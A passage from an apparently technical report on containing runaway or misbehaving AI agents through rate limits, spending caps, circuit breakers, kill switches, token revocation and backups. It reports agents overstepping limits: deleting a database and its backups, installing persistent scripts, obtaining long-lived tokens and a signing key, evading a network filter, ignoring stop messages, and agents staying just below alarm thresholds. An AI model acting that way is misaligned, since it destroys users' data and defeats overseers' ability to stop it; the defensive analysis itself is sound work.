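Yan's study gives some reason for doubt. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than people who were asked about every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the other group. Total time, including setting the rules,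 was not reliably shorter.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The study's design makes it impossible to tell why, because the groups differed in several ways, and late in the study Yan assigned new participants only to the group with rules. The rules also covered whole categories, so people still had to decide about trivial purchases as well as serious ones.

Selective approval also depends on sorting actions correctly. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools into categories based on their descriptions. In a test of "never" rules, it let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. It also classified each tool as a whole, not each use of it, although the same delete tool might remove a scratch file or a customer database.

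The software must also correctly identify which actions are reversible. Claude Code's automated mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because version control normally keeps the old copies. But in the September deletion of stock-option files, the agent also destroyed the store that held those copies.

Many small actions can add up to a costly one. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the rules checked each piece separately, and never when the rules limited the total. A reviewer who is asked to approve only large payments would not see the small ones.

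The remaining prompts then have to show what the action will do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making it clear whether an action can be undone, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

People seem to engage more with some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual commands. Many of the plan rejections probably come from users who want a different approach rather than those who have spotted a danger, but they show that users consider a plan before accepting it. A plan with the step "delete the old volume, including its backups" would give them a better chance of stopping the loss than a prompt showing only the command.

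## Rate limits and spending caps: how much they bound the loss

People may take half an hour to notice and stop a faulty agent, and an agent that acts every five seconds performs 360 actions in that time. A rate limit reduces that number, and a spending cap limits the total cost. Both work without anyone noticing the fault, even if an alert goes unread overnight.

### How a token bucket works

A common design for a rate limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits to act and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that model providers charge for, or with the access tokens that open an account. It works as follows:

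1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. Each action uses one permit.
3. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses the action or makes it wait.
4. New permits arrive at a rate of r a minute, until the bucket is full again.

In T minutes the agent can use at most the b permits it started with and the rT permits that arrive:

actions in T minutes ≤ b + rT

In the customer database example, the agent corrupts 10 records a second for 30 minutes, or 18,000 in all. Suppose each permit covers one changed record, the bucket holds 20 permits, and one more arrives each minute. The agent can then alter at most 20 + 30 = 50 records in the same 30 minutes.

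This result depends on whether a permit covers one record or a whole call. The agent changes 50 records with each call, so the same bucket would let it corrupt 2,500 records if a permit covered a whole call. If a permit covers one record, a 50-record call can never go through because the bucket holds only 20 permits, and the agent would have to work in batches of at most 20.

A bucket also has no effect until it runs low. With one permit per call and 12 calls a minute, this one takes nearly two minutes to empty. The agent runs at full speed during that time and corrupts about 1,100 records.

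### Choosing a limit

To choose a rate, the operator can start from the largest tolerable loss, L, and turn the formula around:

r = (L − b) ÷ T

If the company could tolerate 500 lost records, the exposure time is 30 minutes and the bucket holds 20, then the refill rate r is 16 records a minute. If an alert might go unread for eight hours, r falls to one a minute. The operator should use the longest plausible exposure time, since a rate based on the average would allow far more damage when an alert goes unread for longer. If the bucket's capacity alone exceeds the tolerable loss L, no refill rate is low enough.

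A low rate limit also slows legitimate work. Fixing the 2,000 addresses the agent was assigned takes 3 minutes 20 seconds without a limit.

| Bucket size | Refill per minute | Most records lost in 30 minutes | Time to fix 2,000 addresses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No limit | – | 18,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 33 hours |
| 20 | 16 | 500 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| 500 | 16 | 980 | 1 hour 34 minutes |
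| 2,000 | 1 | 2,030 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |

The last row is probably the best choice for this job. A bucket as large as the job lets the agent work at full speed and still cuts the worst loss by almost 90%. Even if nobody responded for eight hours, the agent could corrupt only 2,480 records instead of all 60,000.

To set a tight limit, the operator has to know the size of the job in advance. If an agent handles refunds, a product recall might bring a month's worth of requests in one day, and a tight limit would then delay customers when they most need the agent. Huang and Zhou use "minimum viable containment" for the tightest limits under which an agent can still do its task, and they consider finding those limits the central challenge in setting them.

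### Damage before the alert

The formula b + rT treats the exposure time as fixed, but slowing an agent can also delay its detection. The monitor in the earlier example needed about 26 actions before it had enough evidence to raise an alert, and a slower agent takes longer to produce them. If the detector needs n actions and people need τ minutes after the alert to decide and stop the agent, then:

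harmful actions = n + rτ

Here r is the number of actions the agent actually takes per minute. A rate limit reduces only the second part, rτ.

Suppose n is 26 and τ is 25 minutes. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 26 + 12 × 25 = 326 harmful actions. At a tenth of that rate, it takes 26 + 1.2 × 25 = 56, which is 83% fewer, even though the alert arrives after about 22 minutes instead of two.

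| Actions per minute | People need 5 minutes | People need 25 minutes | People need 8 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 86 | 326 | 5,786 |
| 1.2 | 32 | 56 | 602 |
| 0.12 | 27 | 29 | 84 |

An agent can corrupt the entire customer database in 1,200 calls, so the 5,786 actions in the top row mean a total loss. When people respond within 25 minutes, slowing the agent from 1.2 actions a minute to 0.12 prevents only 27 more harmful actions but makes all its legitimate work take ten times as long. The operator would then gain more from a monitor that needs fewer actions to raise an alert.

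Nagaraj and Lee advise counting attempted actions as well as completed ones, which can avoid some of the delay. If the agent keeps trying 12 times a minute while the limit lets 1.2 actions through, the monitor collects its 26 observations in just over two minutes. About three harmful actions go through before the alert and 30 after it, so the total falls from 56 to about 33. This works only if the agent keeps trying, because an agent that waits for each permit produces no extra attempts to count.

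A slower rate helps more when the alert doesn't depend on the agent's actions. If a customer will complain at 3 p.m. whatever the agent does, the exposure time stays the same and every action the limit prevents reduces the loss.

### How rate limits fail

A rate limit can't stop a single call that does all the damage. PocketOS's agent needed only one delete command, so even a limit of one call a day would have allowed it.

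Limits also fail when each agent has its own. If 100 agents each have a bucket of 20 permits that refills at one a minute, they can corrupt 5,000 records in 30 minutes. With 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, the total reaches 60,000, which is the whole database. A bucket shared by all agents would keep the total at 50, but one busy agent could use up all the permits. An agent that can start child agents also gains a new bucket with each child, unless the children draw on their parent's.

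Some limits don't cap spending because they count actions instead of money. Ten payments a day could total $10 or $10 million. Developers make a similar mistake when they rely on a maximum number of steps to control spending. Khan tested the step limits of three frameworks on a task with a budget of about half a cent. The limits worked as designed, but with an Anthropic model, spending reached up to 1,395% of the budget.

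A limit can also set off retries. Suppose each refused call goes back to the model as an error, and the model immediately tries again. With one permit per call and the bucket of 20, fixing 2,000 addresses takes 40 successful calls over 20 minutes. At 12 attempts a minute, the agent queries the model about 240 times in that period, so the operator pays for about 200 useless queries. Khan found a likely case of this problem, which the paper calls rate-limit amplification, in the VoltAgent framework. The harness can avoid the waste by waiting for a permit before it queries the model again.

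Agents might also learn to stay just below a limit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about markets in which many agents trade with each other, predicts that advanced agents will do this with any fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out a burst of transactions. It recommends thresholds that change and that the agents can't see. Staying below a threshold matters most when the threshold triggers an alarm, because the alarm never goes off. An agent that stays just below a token bucket's limit still can't take more than b + rT actions. If limits are hidden, however, a developer whose job keeps stopping may not be able to find out why.

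### Charging more for harmful actions

The operator can make a limit reflect harm by requiring more permits for more dangerous actions. For example, reading a record might require no permits, editing one might require 1, emailing a customer 5 and deleting a backup 1,000. If the bucket holds at most 20 permits, the agent could send four emails in a burst but could never delete a backup. A weighted limit can therefore block a single destructive call, which an ordinary limit can't. For payments, requiring one permit per dollar limits the amount spent as well as the number of payments.

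Someone has to choose the weights, though, and the software has to work out the size of an action before it happens. A payment request includes its amount, but for a command to delete the records of every customer inactive since March, the software would first have to count the matching records.

Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents money for the harm they cause to others. In their example, many agents search a shared database, and an agent that fills it with repetitive text makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The fee for adding text would be high if the text were 95% redundant and low if it contained new, verifiable information. They acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so each kind of database would need its own way of estimating what an entry is worth. They also suggest a tiny charge on every interaction between agents to discourage floods of messages.

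Such charges work only if the agent or its owner responds to the cost. An agent in a runaway loop would keep paying until the money ran out, so the operator would still need a spending cap.

### Counting the cost before or after each call

A spending cap works like a bucket that never refills: the refill rate r is zero, so total spending can't exceed the capacity b, however long the agent runs. But a cap on token costs does little to limit other kinds of harm, since a command that deletes a database may cost less than a cent.

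Most of the caps that Khan tested add up the cost after each call, so they stop the agent only once it has exceeded its budget. The alternative is to reserve money before the call. The program estimates the most the call could cost and refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. Otherwise, it subtracts that amount from the budget and returns whatever is unspent after the call.

Khan compared these methods over 30 runs each, using a Claude Sonnet 4 agent that kept retrying a failing task under a two-cent cap.

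| Method | What it limits | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---:|
| Step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | Number of steps | 30 of 30 for each |
| Cost counter added to LangGraph | Money, counted after each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM, a program that passes calls on to providers | Money, counted after each call | 30 of 30 |
| Khan's own program | Money, reserved before each call | 0 of 30 |

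The 30 runs of each method were almost identical because the model's randomness was set to zero, so each row is closer to one observation than to 30. Better evidence comes from 160 runs at several levels of randomness, in which Khan's program never exceeded the cap and never refused a call it should have allowed. Khan designed both the program and the tests, so an independent repeat would be useful.

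The contrast between 30 and 0 also overstates the usual harm of counting spending after each call. A single agent can exceed its cap by at most the cost of its last call. If calls cost 23 cents and the cap is $100, the agent can't spend more than $100.23. The overrun matters when one call is expensive, like the monitoring call in Mastra that could cost $4, or when many agents spend at once.

Reserving also works only if the estimate is high enough. A four-line Python counter that used the same estimates as Khan's program also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. A separate simulation with cruder estimates overspent on models from two providers.

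### When several agents share a budget

When several agents share a spending cap, a race condition can make the cap fail even though every agent checks it. If all of them read the balance before any of them records a cost, each can see enough money for its own call, and together they can spend more than the cap allows.

Khan reproduced this overspend with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69, which is 9 over the budget. One remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Another is to give each agent its own third of the budget.

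| Design | Budget | Calls allowed out of 3 | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Check first, record the cost later | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Lock and reserve | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The overrun is only 9 units, but it grows with the number of agents. If 100 agents checked the balance at the same moment, they could spend 2,300 units from a budget of 60.

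Both remedies refused calls that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have cost 46 of the 60 units, but the program reserved 31 units for each call, so the budget could not hold two reservations at once. If a refused agent had retried after the first call finished, its call would have fit in the remaining 37 units. Equal shares blocked all three calls, because each agent's share was only 20 units. With a budget of 100 units, each share was large enough and all three calls went ahead.

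Khan deliberately wrote the faulty version to copy a mistake from the catalogue of overruns. The 30 overspent runs therefore confirm that the mistake causes overspending whenever the calls together cost more than the budget, but they don't measure how often developers make it. Khan's program is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that uses the same budget twice. An ordinary lock works equally well if the developer remembers to use it.

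### What reserving costs, and where it breaks down

To be safe, Khan's program reserves much more money than most calls need. By default, it reserves 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median is 2.5 times. Khan estimates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would reserve $3,000 a day to cover $500 of spending. The program returns the difference, so the excess matters mainly if the company has to pay in advance or has nearly used up its budget.

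In one live test with a five-cent cap, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks and rejected the other 18, leaving almost a fifth of the budget unspent. When four agents shared the same cap, the program handled requests in the order they arrived, and one agent made 11 calls while another made only two.

Asking the provider to count the prompt's tokens in advance brings the reservation to within about 10% of the actual cost, but it adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, a noticeable delay for an agent that acts every five seconds.

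Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they produce hidden text that the provider charges for. Khan reports that this text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that the setting for the maximum length of an answer doesn't limit it. Some providers do count hidden text towards that maximum, which avoids the problem. Otherwise the program has to reserve enough money for the worst case, which in Khan's tests was 12 to 40 times the actual cost. Khan recommends first limiting the amount of reasoning with the provider's own setting. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens keeps the cost of hidden text to about 1.5 cents per call.

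A cap also fails if the provider under-reports usage. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions at each level of error. When the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 sessions went over the cap, by an average of 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. Correcting the balance against the true bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun from 138% to 23%, but this isn't possible with billing data that arrives hours late.

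### Caps that stop calls and caps that only send alerts

A provider's spending limit reliably bounds the loss only if it blocks further calls. If it only sends an email, an agent in a runaway loop keeps spending until somebody reads the email and stops the agent.

Khan lists account-wide or workspace limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, but the paper is unreliable on which of them stop calls. It describes OpenAI's maximum output setting as a limit on a single call in one place and as a cap on a whole session in another. The difference is large because a limit of 1,000 tokens per call still allows a million tokens over 1,000 calls.

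Providers can change how their spending limits work, so an operator should read the current documentation and test the limit. For example, they could set a $1 limit on a spare account, make calls until the provider refuses one, and compare the final bill with the limit. If calls still go through well past $1, the limit is only an alert or takes effect late.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million in 2012 after a fault in software that contained no AI. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, gives the times and amounts in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

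The fault was in the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so new orders reactivated it on that server. The old code had originally stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed shares and did not retest the code. The server therefore kept sending orders, like an agent in a runaway loop.

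Knight's program sent out millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, these resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

Knight had several chances to stop this:

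- From 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name. Trading opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.
- The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.
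- While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This reactivated the old code on those servers too and made the losses worse.

Knight's staff detected the problem almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause and stopping the orders. The SEC notes that Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

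An automatic stop at $2 million would have acted much sooner. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. Knight might still have lost more than a $2 million position could lose, because some of its position limits did not count orders already on their way to the market. Counting an agent's costs after each call has the same weakness. A stop on that account might also have interrupted normal trading, because the account held positions from several sources.

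A limit on the number of orders would have been harder to set, because the program normally sent a great many. The SEC notes that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the program with those that entered it. That check could have stopped the program from trading more shares than the customer had ordered, however many orders it normally sent.

A US rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in a similar way.

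### Circuit breakers

Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group did have strategies that stopped automatically when their profits or losses passed a limit. Such controls, often called circuit breakers, slow or stop a system only when a measurement crosses a threshold.

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for markets of AI agents. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. A mild breach might lead to higher charges or a rate limit for the agents involved, while a severe one would pause all non-essential activity. The market would return to normal once someone had worked out what had happened and, if necessary, contained the problem.

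The paper reports no test of this and gives no values for the thresholds, and it says many of its measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". Carbowitz and Kumar's system already uses a much simpler circuit breaker that halts an agent after five identical commands.

The n + rτ formula suggests why it is attractive to slow an agent only after it behaves suspiciously. Suppose an agent runs at its full speed of 12 actions a minute until the monitor has seen 26 suspicious actions, and a circuit breaker then slows it to 1.2 a minute for the 25 minutes people need to respond. The agent takes 26 + 30 = 56 harmful actions, the same as one that always runs at the slower rate, but it does legitimate work ten times faster until the breaker trips. If the breaker stopped the agent completely, the total would be 26.

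False alarms limit how sensitive the trigger can be. If the operator accepted one false alarm per hour of normal work instead of one a month, the monitor would need about 13 actions instead of 26, and the total would fall from 56 to 43. But each false alarm would slow the agent for 25 minutes while someone checked it, so the agent would spend nearly 30% of its time at a tenth of its normal speed.

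## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Damage can continue after a person or a circuit breaker triggers an agent's shutdown. Other programs may still be running jobs the agent gave them, and anyone with a copy of its credentials can still use them. Stopping time therefore lasts until the final harmful action, which can come long after the agent's own process has ended.

### What has to end

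| What can still do harm | Why it continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The stop signal has not reached it | A check for the signal before every call |
| A call in progress | Another system is already carrying it out | The call finishes, or someone cancels it in that system |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | Another program holds them | Someone deletes them from the queue or schedule |
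| Child agents | Each runs separately from its parent | The parent passes the signal on, or a time limit runs out |
| Copied credentials | Services accept them from anyone | Someone revokes them, or they expire |

These can all continue at once, so the stopping time depends on which one ends last.

Suppose the customer database agent puts its changes in a queue, and another program carries out one batch of 50 records every five seconds. The stop signal takes two minutes to reach the agent, and by then 36 batches are waiting. If nobody clears the queue, it takes another three minutes to empty, for a total of five minutes of stopping time, as in the original example. Clearing the queue as soon as the agent stops would prevent changes to 1,800 records.

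A common kind of stop switch is a setting that the agent's program looks up online, and it can plausibly take two minutes to work. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a blog post on tianpan.co, lists typical delays: a fraction of a second to save the setting, up to 3 seconds to copy it to other servers, up to 60 seconds while an old copy stays in a cache, and up to another 60 before the program checks for a new one. Because these figures are illustrative, the post recommends timing the real switch in regular drills, so that staff know when to stop waiting and try something else.

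Cancelling a call in progress can leave work half done. A database can usually undo an unfinished change, but a program that has deleted half the files in a folder can't bring them back.

The stop signal also has to go to the harness, because a stop message typed into the chat is only more text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it, as happened in the inbox deletion. Reid and colleagues describe a milder case from mid-2025 in AI Village, where several agents shared a chat and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, another created an empty file with a matching name, and four agents then spent four days looking for the list. People repeatedly told them it did not exist, but the agents kept searching until someone intervened.

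### How long a credential outlives the decision

Ending an agent's process does not affect credentials the agent has copied elsewhere. In July, OpenAI's agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds, and it would have kept running even if the agent that installed it had been stopped.

The quickest way to stop an agent is to revoke its credential, so that the service refuses its requests. But some credentials are signed tokens that state what the holder may do and until when. A service can accept such a token after checking the signature, without contacting the issuer. Unless the service also keeps a list of revoked tokens, a revoked token works until it expires.

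If the token lasts for a time L and the decision to stop comes at a random moment in that period, then:

longest access after the decision = L

average access after the decision = L ÷ 2

An agent with a one-hour token can therefore keep its access for up to another hour, and for half an hour on average. In the database example, the agent has corrupted 15,000 records by the time of the decision to stop it. The table covers the case where the agent has copied its token to a script, which continues to corrupt 10 records a second.

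| Token lifetime | Average access after the decision | Records lost in total, with average access | New tokens needed per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 16,500 | 288 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 33,000 | 24 |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | All 60,000 | 3 |

Short token lifetimes reduce the loss but make every agent depend on the service that issues the tokens. If that service fails for ten minutes, all agents with five-minute tokens stop working.

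Half an hour may also be too low. If the harness renews a one-hour token every 30 minutes, the newest token always has between 30 and 60 minutes left, or 45 on average. An agent that has collected several tokens keeps its access until the last one expires, which takes 50 minutes on average for five one-hour tokens of random ages.

Token expiry doesn't help if the agent can obtain new tokens. The operator has to block renewal and replace any signing key the agent may have read, since a stolen key can be used to make new tokens, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI's agents had also obtained year-long tokens on 9 July, which had about 355 days left when staff began stopping the runs. OpenAI then removed from its research environment the package store that had issued these tokens, so they presumably no longer gave access to anything.

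Revoking a token is harder when several agents share it, because the others lose access too. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and permissions, which would let staff cut off one agent without interrupting the rest.

### Stopping child agents

Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 report on systems of several agents, list three controls for child agents that outlive their parent:

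- Recursive shutdown: an agent that receives a stop signal passes it on to its children.
- Limited lifespans: each agent shuts down automatically after a set time.
- Population and resource caps: the platform limits how many child agents can run at once and how many calls and resources they can use.

In the earlier example, each agent starts three children, and four generations bring the total to 121 agents. If each agent checks for a signal from its parent once a minute, the signal can take four minutes to reach the youngest generation. If one of the first three children crashes before passing it on, the signal never reaches that child's 39 descendants.

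A 30-minute time limit would stop those 39 agents, but only if their children can't outlast them. If every new agent gets a fresh 30 minutes, each one can start a child in its last minute, and the chain can continue indefinitely. So a child's deadline should be no later than its parent's. With that rule, a cap of 20 agents at a time, and one call per agent every five seconds, the agents could make at most 20 × 12 × 30 = 7,200 calls in 30 minutes.

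Reid and colleagues give no test results for any of the three controls. For recursive shutdown, they cite a 2023 paper on governing agents. The arithmetic shows what the controls would achieve if they worked. It is still an open question how often a stop signal fails to reach a child agent.

### OpenAI's shutdown tools

In early September, OpenAI was still developing the automatic shutdown tools it had described after the July incident, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI prépare un arrêt automatique pour ses agents IA*. The article cites a letter from OpenAI to two members of Congress, which Reuters had seen.

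OpenAI has since announced a shutdown system called Control Room. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that the system was already in use for every experiment on the company's most advanced models when it was announced. OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days.

Each experiment has an identification number, which researchers attach to every request it sends to a model. The programs that run the models check with Control Room before they answer. When an engineer stops an experiment, these programs refuse all its requests, whichever model or server it uses, while other experiments continue. In serious enough cases, a monitoring model can stop the experiment without waiting for a person.

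Researchers write their own experiment code and change it constantly, but OpenAI runs its models with only a few programs. With the check in those programs, the stop works even if the experiment's code is faulty. It should also stop child agents at once if their requests have the same number, because they can't continue without the model.

OpenAI says the model's last answer comes at most 35 seconds after the stop order. The delay comes from a cache that handles the large number of requests, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time, and 1,200 such agents could take 8,400.

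If Control Room fails, the programs refuse every request to the research models until it works again. This prevents anyone from disabling the stop by sabotaging Control Room, but an ordinary fault also halts all the research that Control Room covers.

Control Room cuts off only the model. Staff still have to clear queues, end scripts and revoke credentials. If agents have shared credentials between runs, as they did in July, staff may have to stop more than one experiment. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's services for developers, which have separate shutdown mechanisms. No independent organisation has published a check of Control Room.

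Few other figures for stopping time exist, and they measure different things:

| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| Smart-home test described earlier | One stop command at the busiest site, 99th percentile | 2.3 seconds |
| Control Room | From the stop order to the model's last answer | At most 35 seconds, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Ending the run after an alert | 2.5 hours |
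| OpenAI evaluations, July 2026 | From the first stopped runs to the deletion of an administrator account that an agent had created | 7 hours 18 minutes |

In the September case, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. Staff received an alert within 15 minutes. Clubic doesn't separate the time they spent deciding from the time spent stopping the run, so Control Room might have saved most of the 2.5 hours or very little.

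A stop that affects only one experiment is also easier to justify than a broad one, because a false alarm does little harm. Staff may hesitate to order a stop that delays research by weeks. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined the workloads one by one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), a significant number were still paused in mid-August.

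### When a loss is still recoverable

Repair should wait until everything has stopped. If someone restores the customer database while the agent's script still has a working token, the script will overwrite the restored addresses too. The agent that caused the damage is a poor choice to repair it. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse by trying to fix it.

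Operators can keep old data in several ways. Delayed deletion hides data at first and erases it later. Versioned storage keeps the previous copy whenever a file changes, and a backup is a separate copy from a particular time. The data is recoverable only if:

time to notice the loss + time to start the recovery < retention period

Suppose an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the hosting company keeps deleted data for 48 hours. The owner can recover it until 6 p.m. on Sunday. If staff first notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and they are 15 hours too late.

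If staff work from 9 to 5 on weekdays and notice any deletion as soon as they are at work, they miss the deadline only for deletions between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Saturday. That is 16 of the week's 168 hours, so about 10% of deletions at random times would be permanent. With a public holiday on Monday, the share rises to 24%. It would be higher for data that people rarely open.

Some services allow more time. Replit (2025) keeps deleted databases for 7 days, and Neo4j's *Delete and restore projects* describes a 30-day recovery period. Either would cover a long weekend. The database company ScyllaDB used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, or up to 60 days if the customer chooses. Longer retention uses more storage and keeps data that someone may have had good reason to delete.

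Delayed deletion wouldn't help with the corrupted addresses, because the agent overwrites records without deleting them. The company would need a backup made before the first bad change. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. The table shows what a customer using all three schedules could restore.

| Corruption noticed after | Newest backup without corruption | Age of the restored data |
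|---|---|---:|
| 3 days | Daily | 3 to 4 days |
| 10 days | Weekly | 10 to 17 days |
| 40 days | Monthly | 40 to 70 days |
| 90 days | None | – |

Slow detection therefore does harm even when a clean backup exists, because restoring it also discards the good changes made since. Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss. The database archives a log of every change, and staff can restore the database to any moment the log covers, such as one second before the agent's first mistake. To identify that moment, they need a reliable record of the agent's calls. With ordinary backups, a wrong guess can cause further loss, since restoring one on Railway removes any newer ones.

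The safeguard also has to be out of the agent's reach. At ScyllaDB, the request that deletes a cluster can also set the backup retention to zero, so an agent with permission to delete clusters could remove the protection in the same call. At least one backup copy should be stored where none of the agent's credentials give access, unlike the backups PocketOS relied on.

### What Railway changed

Railway (2025) introduced a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes in August 2025, eight months before the PocketOS deletion. The grace period didn't help PocketOS because it did not yet cover deletions made through Railway's API, the interface that programs use. Railway extended it to those deletions within a week of the incident (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Railway also planned to make it clearer to users what access each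 token gives.

A 48-hour delay would have been more than enough for PocketOS, whose founder alerted Railway within ten minutes. Abdelwahab claims that the same problem can no longer happen, but a support case from June casts doubt on this. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, Railway customer whoszsubham (2026) describes deleting a live project from the command line while clearing out empty duplicates. Railway's support replied that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and that deletions made from the command line or through the API were immediate and permanent.

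The new delay may have covered volumes deleted on their own but not those deleted with a whole project, or the reply may have been out of date. The customer had no backups, and the thread closed without a reported recovery. Other customers could check whether they can recover a deleted project by deleting a throwaway one the way their agent would and then trying to restore it.

In another support case, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway confirmed the 48-hour delay for a volume deleted from the command line and through the API. The customer, meirelon, had repeated the deletion several times because Railway reported success but still listed the volume. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. The customer suggested a message saying that the volume was queued for deletion.

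The soft-deleted volume is frozen during the 48 hours, according to a Railway reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. To recover it, someone must use a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. The email also works as an alert if somebody reads it in time and the agent can't access the mailbox.

### What nobody can undo

Nobody can recall leaked data once someone else has a copy. An operator can replace a leaked password, which makes the copy useless, but can't replace a customer's medical history. The sender of a wrong email can only send a correction, and the recipient may already have acted on the first message. Most payments are final unless the recipient agrees to return the money. Banks can reverse some card payments, but nobody can reverse an ordinary cryptocurrency transfer.

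An operator can gain time by holding such actions before they take effect. Suppose another program holds an agent's outgoing emails for an hour. If people detect the fault and stop the agent within 30 minutes, they can delete every bad email before it leaves. If they take eight hours, the emails from the first seven hours have already gone out. In general, if the exposure time is T, a hold of length H shortens the period in which harm gets out to T − H, or to zero if H is longer than T.

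The hold also delays every legitimate action, so its length has to suit the work. A supplier can usually wait a day for a payment, but a customer locked out of an account shouldn't have to wait an hour for the email that lets them back in.
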